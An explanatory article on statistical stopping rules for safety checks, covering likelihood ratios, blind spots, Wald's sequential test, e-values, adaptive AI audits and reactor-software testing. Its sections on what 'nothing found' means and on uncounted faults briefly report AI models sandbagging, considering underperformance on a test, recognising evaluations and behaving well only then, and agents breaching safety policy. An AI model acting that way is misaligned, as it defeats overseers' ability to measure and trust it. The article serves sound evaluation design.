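# Stopping rules for safety checks: when a clean result should end the investigation

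## What a clean result tells you

A stopping rule for safety checks sets out, before the checking begins, when investigators will stop looking for a fault and what they may then conclude. Doctors need such a rule when a scan shows no tumour, and search crews need one when a stretch of seabed turns out to be empty. AI developers need one too. According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. The reassuring finding in these evaluations is usually that testers looked for something dangerous and did not find it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with the rest of AI research, where researchers try to show that a system can do something. Safety researchers have to give evidence that a behaviour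 is absent, even under conditions that no tester tried.

Four kinds of check recur in this work. An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks or prompts and scores its responses. An alignment audit systematically searches a model for harmful aims or tendencies, usually before release. A monitor reads a model's outputs, actions or reasoning while the model is in use and flags suspect ones. Monitors are now commonly language models themselves, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. An interpretability probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, to detect a property such as deception.

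A clean result means that a check ran and reported no fault. A check that nobody ran gives no result, so a gap in a list of checks is not a clean result. The question is when a clean result may end the search and when it should lead to another check.

### From error rates to odds

A check has two error rates. The miss rate is the probability that the check comes back clean when the fault is present, and sensitivity is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the check reports a fault when there is none, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. To calculate the probability that a particular system has the fault, investigators need both rates and a prior, which is the probability they gave the fault before running the check.

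The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9: one chance of a fault for every nine chances of none. Medical statisticians attach to each test result a likelihood ratio, which Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define as how many times more, or less, likely that result is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. For a clean result this comes to

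likelihood ratio = miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

and Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

odds of a fault after the check = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A clean result is therefore evidence against a fault exactly when the fault would have made that result less likely, that is, when the ratio is below 1. That evidence may be very weak. At a ratio of 1, the result doesn't change the odds of a fault, and only then is it true that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

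The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on the check's false-alarm rate as well as its miss rate. Kaur considers a red-team campaign, an organised attempt to provoke harmful output, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models. If it also succeeds against 90% of acceptable models, a failed campaign is equally likely with either kind (0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1), so it gives no information about which kind was tested. If it succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models, a failed campaign is 0.11 times as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one (0.1 ÷ 0.9), which is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

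Suppose a check has a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the prior probability of a fault is 10%. These numbers are invented, but not absurd. The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44. After a clean result, odds of 1 to 9 become odds of about 1 to 20, and the probability of a fault falls from 10% to 4.7%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 have the fault and 900 do not. The check passes 40 of the faulty ones and 810 of the sound ones, so 40 of the 850 that pass, or 4.7%, have the fault.

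A ratio of 0.44 is moderate evidence by the rule of thumb for doctors in *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, which counts ratios between 0.2 and 0.5 as moderate grounds for ruling out a disease and treats disease as very unlikely only below 0.1. The paper's own example, an ECG reading with 79% sensitivity and 79.5% specificity, has a ratio of 0.26. Kaur calculates a weaker ratio, 0.77, for 520 harmless answers to 520 test prompts, comparing a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000.

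Such labels rate the check without accounting for the prior probability of a fault. If the prior is 50%, a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 0.44 leaves a 31% probability of a fault. If the prior is 1%, the same result leaves less than half a percent. Reporting only that "the check was clean" omits both the prior and the likelihood ratio, so readers can't calculate the remaining probability of a fault.

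Kaur proposes measuring the miss rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Testers measure how often their procedure brings out the ability in that model. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the rate, and that without it a clean result "cannot be weighed at all". That is a little too strong, since a rough bound on the miss rate would give a rough bound on the ratio, but a conclusion based on a guessed miss rate is also a guess.

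### A second clean run

Suppose investigators run the same check again and it comes back clean again. If the misses are independent, so that a fault which escaped the first run has the usual 60% chance of showing up in the second, the ratio applies twice. The probability falls to 2.1%. If instead both runs share the same weakness and the second merely reproduces the first, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 4.7%. (Should the second run repeat the misses but throw up fresh false alarms, the probability even creeps up to 5.2%, because the run then weeds out sound systems only.)

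Most real checks lie between these two cases. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) models the link between two medical tests as a hidden factor that changes the sensitivity of both. In the simplest version, patients fall into two groups, and the link depends on the product of the two tests' differences in sensitivity between the groups. The link therefore disappears if either test is equally sensitive in both groups. A second check with the same miss rate as the first can thus be worth far more than a repeat of the first, provided that whatever causes the first to miss problems does not affect the second.

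The same arithmetic sets a floor under repeated runs. Call the blind spot u: the share of possible faults that a check cannot show however often anyone repeats it. With a prior p, there are three possibilities at the outset:

- a fault that the check can show, with probability p(1 − u)
- a fault that it cannot show, with probability pu
- no fault, with probability 1 − p

Each clean run shrinks the first possibility relative to the others, and after enough runs it is negligible. The other two keep their proportions, because a clean result is exactly as likely with an invisible fault as with no fault. Endless clean runs therefore leave a probability of

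pu ÷ (pu + 1 − p).

For p = 10% and u = 30%, the floor is 0.03 ÷ 0.93, or 3.2%. Repeated clean runs approach it quickly. Suppose 30 of the 100 faulty systems in the example have invisible faults, and the overall miss rate stays at 40%. The probability that a system is faulty is then 3.5% after a second clean run and 3.3% after a third, and all later runs together lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

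| Of 1,000 systems | Faulty and clean so far | Sound and clean so far | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one clean run | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| After two, independent misses | 16 | 729 | 2.1% |
| After two, 30% blind spot | 27 | 729 | 3.5% |
| After two, second a copy of the first | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |

After a certain point, more unanimous results can weaken a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It then supposes that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. After the first handful,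 each further witness who agrees lowers that probability, because someone in a fair line-up would probably have disagreed by then, and a badly run line-up becomes the better explanation.

A safety check can fail without anyone noticing, for instance when a misconfigured monitor reports "clean" no matter what passes through it. If a check has a 10% false-alarm rate and its false alarms are independent, the chance of fifty clean runs in a row on a sound system is about one in 200. A streak that long is therefore a reason to find out whether the check still works.

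Investigators can also easily overcount trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting over with another operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

### Four meanings of "nothing found"

Using the formulas means assuming that the miss rate describes the check as it was carried out that day. Investigators write "nothing found" in at least four different situations, and that assumption is safe in only one of them.

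A clean result may come from a sound check that covered the right place and found nothing. The arithmetic describes this case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also asks for this kind of check when it treats a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. A severe test here means one with a low miss rate for the fault in question.

A check can also come back clean because it did not cover the place where the fault was. Coverage is the part of the relevant records, situations or behaviours that a check looked at. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists some ways coverage can fall short: tests leave out an ability, try too narrow a range of conditions, or examine components one by one when the dangerous behaviour arises from their combination. Even a test that looks thorough can have such a gap. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation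 of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents, AI systems that were managing code repositories and shop transactions under a written policy on safe actions. Nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully involved a breach of that policy. An evaluation that scored only task success would have passed all of those runs, even if repeated, and missed the breaches recorded in the logs.

Sometimes a result looks clean because someone read a sign of a problem in the record as harmless. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes a run in which o3, an OpenAI model, considered in its written reasoning whether to underperform on a test of its abilities, and then gave an honest answer. One reader may take that for a passing thought and another for a warning, but the score is the same either way. When the worry is a misread sign, the right remedy is to have the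 existing record reviewed by a second reader who does not know, or does not accept, the first reader's explanation, rather than to run the test again.

Finally, the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes frontier models as increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The experts the institute interviewed disagreed about how much weight to give "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Suppose a faulty model recognises half of all tests and behaves well in those. A miss rate of 40% then rises to 70%, and the probability of a fault after a clean result rises from 4.7% to 8%. A positive control does not reveal this unless the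 reference model recognises tests as often as the real one does, which is why Kaur warns that the measured rate may make the check look better than it is.

### When to stop and when to escalate

The escalation threshold is the remaining probability of a fault above which a clean result does not end the investigation. Escalation means moving to a stronger or different check, or restricting how people may use the system. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm a missed fault would do compared with a needless delay.

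A stopping rule combines such a threshold with a plan for the runs. Investigators have to fix both in advance, as the statistician Abraham Wald did with the limits in his sequential test. Otherwise, a team in the running example could rerun the check after every alarm, up to three runs in all, and report the first clean one. If the runs are independent, 78% of faulty systems would pass, along with nearly all the sound ones. The reported result would look like any other clean result, but its ratio would be 0.78 instead of 0.44, and it would leave the probability of a fault at 8%.

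An investigator can stop too early, by accepting a clean result while the probability of a fault is still above the threshold, or can fail to stop at all. Repeating checks indefinitely wastes time and money, and it also produces false alarms. At a 10% false-alarm rate, ten independent runs on a sound system give at least one false alarm about 65% of the time. A sceptic can also keep an investigation open without further runs, by dismissing every clean result on the grounds that a dangerous model would have looked clean anyway. That may be true of a given check, but it means setting the ratio at 1, so that a clean result is no evidence either way. A sceptic who believes this of every possible check has no reason to ask for another one.

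Which error a team is making depends on the threshold and on how the misses are related. With a threshold of 5%, one clean run in the example is enough. With a threshold of 3%, two clean runs are enough if the misses are independent. But if the check has a 30% blind spot, repeating it cannot bring the probability of a fault below 3.2%, so no number of clean runs can meet the 3% threshold. The team then has to find a check that can detect faults in that blind spot, or restrict the system's use.

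## Wald's sequential test: limits set before testing starts

Abraham Wald worked out how to set such limits in 1943, in response to a problem in weapons inspection. Firing a shell destroys it, so a buyer has to fire a sample to judge whether the rest are good enough. The usual plans fixed the sample size beforehand, which could mean firing thousands of rounds of new ordnance.

Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) retells the story from the recollections of W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. An officer told Wallis that a "wise and experienced" observer could often see within a few thousand or even a few hundred rounds that the ammunition was much better or much worse than hoped, and wondered whether someone could devise a mechanical rule for stopping early. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected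 that a test designed for early stopping might outperform the best test of a fixed size, but they doubted that they could work out the mathematics quickly. They got permission to consult Wald, whose time was supposedly "too valuable to be wasted". Wald was noncommittal at first, and the next day he phoned to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could tell Wallis and Friedman how to make them.

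Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In a companion paper of the same year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, he leaves the investigator "at liberty to decide what risks of wrong decisions he can afford". The investigator chooses these risks before testing starts, and they determine when it stops.

### The running likelihood ratio

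Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two exact hypotheses. Suppose a team wants to tell an AI system that fails in 1% of trials, which the team would call unsafe, from one that fails in 0.1%, which it would accept. Assuming that the trials are independent, the team recalculates one number after each of them:

running ratio = probability of the results so far at a 1% failure rate ÷ their probability at a 0.1% failure rate.

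The ratio starts at 1. A clean trial multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. A failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.

Before the first trial, the team chooses two error probabilities. The probability of rejecting a system with the 0.1% rate is α, and the probability of accepting one with the 1% rate is β. These are the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of the test as a whole, not of a single trial. The rule is then to

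- reject the system as soon as the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α
- accept it as soon as the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)
- run another trial as long as the ratio lies between the two.

The lower limit, β/(1 − α), has the same form as the likelihood ratio of a clean result, miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate). The reason is that any sequence of results ending at the lower limit is at most β/(1 − α) times as probable with an unsafe system as with an acceptable one. Adding up all such sequences gives the same bound for the overall probability of acceptance. The upper limit follows from the same argument applied to rejections. Both limits are approximate, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. This has little effect on the error rates. With α and β both set at 5%, neither true rate can exceed 5.3%.

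With both error rates set at 5%, the limits are 19 and 0.053. After 326 clean trials in a row, the ratio reaches the lower limit and the team accepts. A failure multiplies the ratio by 10, which takes about 254 more clean trials to offset.

| Failures so far | The team accepts at trial | The team rejects if the latest failure came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | never on one failure |
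| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |

A fixed plan with the same two error rates needs roughly 630 trials and accepts the system if at most two fail. The sequential test takes about 410 trials on average if the system fails 0.1% of the time, and about 250 if it fails 1% of the time. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer trials on average under either hypothesis. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, whose trials are expensive, and its three verdicts are pass, fail and continue testing.

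Some tests run much longer than the average. At a failure rate of about 0.4%, or one failure in 255 trials, failures push the ratio up about as fast as clean trials bring it down, so the test can take a long time to finish. It will also accept such a system slightly more than half the time, although the failure rate is about four times the rate the team called acceptable. Acceptance therefore shows that a system with a rate of 1% or more would have had little chance of passing, not that the rate is 0.1%.

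The choice of acceptable rate also affects how much testing is needed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of testing for assisted and automated driving, describes one published way of deriving the alternative hypothesis as arbitrary, yet with a significant effect on the amount of testing. In the AI example, if the team keeps 1% as the unsafe rate but calls 0.5% acceptable instead of 0.1%, the shortest clean run that leads to acceptance grows from 326 trials to 585, and the average test for a system at the acceptable rate grows from about 410 trials to more than 1,700. A team could shorten its test simply by assuming a better system, so it has to fix the acceptable rate beforehand too.

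### Why repeated looks spoil a p-value

Most researchers use p-values instead of Wald's limits. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the observed ones if the hypothesis being tested, called the null hypothesis, is true. Someone who rejects the null whenever the p-value is 5% or less will reject a true null at most 5% of the time. This guarantee applies when the data are analyzed once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

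Suppose testers want to reject the null hypothesis that a system fails in at least 1% of trials. Three fixed plans would each keep the chance of wrongly rejecting it just under 5%: 299 trials with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. If the testers instead start with 299 trials, extend to 473 if they see a failure, and extend again to 628 if they have seen more than one, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has three chances to pass and does so 9.3% of the time.

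If researchers can check their data any number of times, the p-value will eventually fall below 5% even when the null hypothesis is true. Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. One of them, Anscombe, called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Researchers continued to do it despite the warnings. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. The lead researcher on a well-known study of "power posing", who later disavowed its conclusion, recalled running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way, which had seemed at the time like a way to save money.

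AI testers have the same motive, since trials cost money and the results arrive one at a time. Wald's test lets them check the results after every trial because its limits already account for repeated checks, but they have to follow its stopping rule to the end. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) contrasts Wald's approach, which specifies a particular stopping rule, with newer "anytime-valid" methods, which let the statistician stop at an unplanned time.

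### E-values and the 1/α limit

The newer methods use e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that testers calculate from the data, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running series of e-values whose expected value when testing stops is at most 1 under the same hypothesis, whatever stopping rule the testers use.

Ramdas and colleagues explain this as a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the null were true. She may change her bets after every observation and stop whenever she likes, but she can't borrow. If the null is true, no strategy makes money on average. If she turns one dollar into twenty, either she was lucky or the null is false.

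Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits the probability that a bettor against the null gets rich by luck. If she starts with 1 dollar and the null is true, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. To see why, suppose she stops betting if she reaches 20 dollars. Her expected wealth on stopping is at most 1 dollar, and it is at least 20 times the probability that she reaches 20 dollars, so that probability can't exceed 1/20. Testers who reject the null when the e-process reaches 20 will therefore reject a true null at most 5% of the time, even if they look after every trial.

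For two exact hypotheses, the natural e-process is again the running likelihood ratio, with the null in the denominator. Koolen and Grünwald (2022), in *Log-optimal anytime-valid E-values*, proved that it is also the best choice for a null with a single exact rate, in the sense that no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm if the alternative is true, whatever the stopping rule. Unlike Wald's test, the basic version of an e-process test has only one limit, so the testers never accept the null. If the evidence never reaches that limit, they continue or give up without a verdict.

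### Clearing a system means rejecting "it is unsafe"

An e-process can only reject its null hypothesis, so a test whose null is "the system is safe" cannot clear a system. Many testers would naturally choose that null, and it is a reasonable one when searching for faults. But ten trials without a failure will not reject it, and neither would running no trials. A system that fails 1% of the time will get through ten trials without a failure 90% of the time.

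To clear the system, the testers must collect enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that it is unsafe. If the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 1%, and the alternative is that it is 0.1%, each clean trial now multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.999/0.99, about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. At a rate of exactly 1%, these bets are fair (0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1), and at any higher rate she loses money on average, so the guarantee covers every rate from 1% upwards. After 332 clean trials, the e-value reaches 20 and the testers can reject the null.

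On a clean run, Wald's test needs 33 more trials than the 299 required by the fixed plan that allows no failures. That seems a small increase for being able to check the results after every trial and continue after a failure.

Some recent work on AI sets up the question this way. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) concerns language models that act only when their confidence passes a threshold, and it runs an e-process for each threshold against an "unsafe null". In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI evaluation, an evaluator fixes the highest tolerable failure rate before the test. The claim that a system meets this limit is supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is at or below it. Otherwise the claim is unresolved, which is "not synonymous with safe". Repeated looks at the data make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable, just as they do a p-value. *CELEUS* (2026)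 uses e-processes to construct intervals for a language model's average loss that stay valid as the evaluation proceeds. An evaluator could apply R-BED's rule to such intervals and stop as soon as the upper end is low enough.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that people gain from using a model. If an experiment finds no significant uplift, the paper recommends an equivalence test instead of a claim of "no significant difference". An equivalence test assumes the effect lies outside limits set beforehand until the data show it lies inside them. The paper also recommends samples large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect at least 95% of the time, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

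### Sequential tests of AI systems in 2026

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply Wald's test to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A "success" in their trials means the model completed the dangerous task, and the evaluator wants to conclude that the true success rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests for a fixed number of trials and a sequential version that gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. This is consistent with the example above, where the saving on an acceptable system is about a third. They also re-examined published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

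Evaluators usually test for more than one ability. Suppose they run ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing an ability that the model has. If the model has all ten abilities, they will wrongly clear at least one about 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi supply corrections for this. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten tests, this raises the e-value limit from 20 to 200 and the clean run needed for each ability from 332 trials to 586.

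*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends applying such corrections leniently, because strict ones can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible, since they concern opposite nulls. A correction makes it harder to report a danger when the null is "no harm", and harder to report safety when the null is "unsafe". A developer who releases a model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need the correction for that decision, because a model with a dangerous ability still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that ability.

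All of this assumes that testers draw their trials from a known distribution. In practice, auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one in light of the last. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such an audit can establish. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs, making up at least a set share of all inputs, on which the system's average score falls below a set threshold. Then they test two null hypotheses side by side:

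- The model's null is that there are no failure modes. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of a fault.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will have settled on a failure mode by the time a budget of m observations runs out. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

Each null gets its own e-process, and the audit ends when either e-process reaches 1/α. The two nulls can't both be true, so the overall error stays at α without a correction. The auditor can reject the model's null at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no useful test of the auditor's null exists before observation m. Until then, an auditor who is about to find the fault may have the same record as one who never will. An audit can therefore end early if it finds a fault, but it can't pass the model until the budget is spent.

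A pass still concerns only that auditor's search, but another theorem gives the condition under which it means more. An auditing strategy is asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the search eventually concentrates on groups that score below the threshold. For such an auditor, the two nulls become opposites as the budget grows without limit, so passing the audit is equivalent to having no failure modes. Some simple strategies qualify, such as sampling at random and fitting a model that predicts where the system does badly. But the theorem applies only in the limit, and it doesn't show how close an auditor with 50 cases is to that limit.

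Zhou and colleagues took 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated systems that did worse on chemistry, with a threshold of 85% correct. An auditor who already knew where the fault lay could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations; the paper's headline figure is "as few as 20". These small numbers come from audits that found a large fault: in the worst simulated case, the system got only 25% to 40% of the chemistry questions right. They don't show how many observations it takes to clear a system of a rare failure. Auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed the fault and passed the faulty system. The statistics were correct, since the system had passed those audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for robustness. When the system was sound, the better auditors needed more observations to pass it.

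The same paper also tests a real language-model pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the audit's threshold of 83%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An auditor checking only the overall average would have passed the pipeline, but the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

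### Faults that never enter the count

Wald's limits and e-processes control the chance of a wrong conclusion about the events that testers count. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers tried to provoke harm, scored the answers and sampled the prompts. A test can therefore correctly reject the claim that "this procedure produces harm in at least 1% of trials" even though the model does harm much more often under a procedure that nobody tried.

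A model may also recognise the evaluation and decide once to behave well throughout. By Kaur's argument, hundreds of clean answers then carry no more information than that single decision, although each would still update the running ratio as if it were new evidence. For this reason, when someone argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, UK AISI wants the argument to include evidence that the evaluators guarded against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and against failing to draw the ability out.

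Suppose the prior probability that a system is unsafe is 10%. If the test can trigger every kind of fault, acceptance at the lower limit of 0.053 reduces that probability to 0.6%. If the test cannot trigger 30% of the possible faults, unsafe systems pass 33.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the probability that an accepted system is unsafe is 3.8%. Lowering β from 5% to 1% reduces that probability only to 3.5%, while lengthening the shortest clean run that leads to acceptance from 326 trials to 504.

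## Zero failures in testing: reactor software and AI benchmarks

If a system fails in a share p of independent trials, the probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, every failure rate that would have given such a run a probability below 5%. The highest rate left is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 takes 4,603 clean trials.

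Such a test often fails good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials passes 1% of the time, as intended. But a system that fails once in 10,000, ten times better than required, passes only 63% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system has to fail less than once in about 90,000 trials. The test has a low miss rate but, unless the system is far better than required, a high false-alarm rate. So testers need to know in advance what they will do after a failure.

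### A protection system for a nuclear reactor

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, take up this question for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They don't name the plant, but their description fits Sizewell B in the United Kingdom. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give the targets there as one failure in 1,000 demands for the software and one in 10,000 for a hardwired secondary system. A demand is a set of sensor readings that requires a shutdown. Littlewood and Wright call the software's target comparatively modest and explain that the plant had other lines of defence if the software failed.

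The conditions came close to what the arithmetic assumes. The utility owned a simulator, and everyone involved agreed that it could produce demands with the same statistical properties as real ones and that they could tell whether each response from the software was correct. Real demands are far apart and the system restarts in between, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent. The plan was to run 5,000 demands and accept no failures. The licence rested on qualitative arguments, and the utility offered the test as additional evidence.

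### Keeping the failure in the count

If the software fails on demand 1,000, the engineers find and remove the fault, because no regulator would license a reactor system with a known fault. The regulator in this case then wanted to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test, which seemed cautious because it gave no credit for the 999 clean demands.

Littlewood and Wright point out that restarting the test also means ignoring the failure, which may be a sign of poor design or poor work. A team allowed unlimited restarts will eventually pass, even if it never repairs anything. Software that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, so it is more likely than not to have passed by the 69th.

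Their alternative is to keep counting every demand and failure from the beginning, as if the repair had changed nothing. They start from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and require a 99% probability that the rate is below one in 1,000. That takes 4,602 demands in total if none fails and 6,635 if one does, so after a failure on demand 1,000, the software needs another 5,635 clean demands. As with Wald's limits, testers can calculate these totals before testing starts.

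The rule has an odd consequence. If the failure comes at the very end of the first test, on demand 4,602, only 2,033 more clean demands are necessary, so software that has just failed faces a shorter test than before. Littlewood and Wright trace this to the way the requirement is worded. A 99% probability that the rate is below one in 1,000 leaves a 1% probability that it is higher, perhaps much higher. The regulator really wants to know whether the software will work when it is needed. They therefore prefer to require a high probability that the next m demands will all succeed. With the uniform prior, after n clean demands, this probability is

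(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

After 4,602 clean demands it is 99% for the next 46 demands, but only 82% for the next 1,000.

Under this requirement, a failure always makes the next test longer. When m is small, the probability of a failure in the next m demands is roughly m × (failures so far + 1) ÷ total demands. The first failure doubles the numerator, so the total must also double to keep the probability the same.

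| Failures so far | Total demands for a 99% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Littlewood and Wright argue that a failure should still count against the software after engineers have removed the fault, because nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the failure rate. The limited evidence suggests that the contributions of single faults differ by several orders of magnitude and can be so small that even a perfect repair changes almost nothing. A repair can also introduce a new and worse fault. They concede that their rule doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout, so a regulator could reasonably ask for more than the rule requires. An AI developer who retrains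 a model after a failed evaluation has the same problem, probably in a worse form, because retraining can change behaviour well beyond the fault it was meant to remove.

### How much the prior contributes

The totals in the table also depend on the uniform prior, which Littlewood and Wright chose to represent ignorance. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, for example that there is a 75% probability that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. They then calculate the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

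Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recalculated Littlewood and Wright's totals in this way. They divided the possible failure rates into three ranges, with limits in one version at one in a million and one in 10,000. Each range kept the probability that the uniform prior gives it, but they made no assumption about how that probability is spread within the range. For a 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands, the total rose from 4,602 to 46,861 if there are no failures, and from 9,229 to 52,320 if there is one. Assessors who can't defend the exact shape of the uniform prior thus need about ten times as many clean demands. (Assessors with good evidence about how the software was built could start from a more favourable prior.)

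After a failure, even an unlimited number of clean demands may not be enough. In the three-range version, the worst-case prior puts the middle range's probability at the upper end of that range, so an endless clean run can only convince the assessors that the true failure rate is at that upper end. If the upper end is above about one in 4,600, the probability of getting through the next 46 demands without a failure never reaches 99%. The assessors would then need other evidence strong enough to justify a belief about lower failure rates.

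### When more clean tests lower confidence

These calculations treat the demands as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If a failure is more likely after another failure than after a success, the results are positively correlated and come in clusters. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a thousand clean tests provide no more evidence than one. Something close to this can happen if all the tests are easy, if the test generator never produces the inputs that cause failures, or if the procedure for judging the outputs misses failures.

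A simplified example shows what follows. The target is a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, and the assessors consider three possibilities:

- The rate is one in 100,000 and the tests are independent (75%).
- The rate is just above the target and the tests are independent (24%).
- The rate is just above the target and every test turns out like the first (1%).

The table compares their confidence that the system meets the target with the confidence of assessors who are sure the tests are independent and assign the whole 25% to the system being unreliable.

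| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are surely independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

At first, clean tests mainly make an unreliable system with independent tests less likely, so confidence rises. But even the good system fails once in 100,000 tests on average, so it would pass 500,000 in a row less than 1% of the time. An unreliable system whose tests all give the same result would do so 99.99% of the time, so it becomes the better explanation as the clean record grows. The same thing happened in the police line-up, where agreement among too many witnesses suggested that the procedure was badly run.

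The decline depends on the pessimistic assumption that the good system is no better than one in 100,000. Assessors who thought it might be much better would not lose confidence so soon. Salako and Zhao also consider assessors who are 70% sure that a simple reactor system contains no faults. A faultless system always produces a clean record, so their confidence never falls, but it does level off. Perfectly correlated tests, like repeated checks with the same blind spot, leave some doubt that more testing can't remove. If the assessors also give a 1% probability to an unreliable system with such tests, their confidence can't rise above 98.6%, so no amount of clean testing supports a claim at 99%.

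Testing can also be useless from the start. If assessors can't rule out that test results are positively correlated whenever the system is unreliable, an unreliable system is about as likely to pass every test as a faultless one. In the worst case, a clean record then leaves their confidence at 70%, where it started. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to collect stronger evidence before testing.

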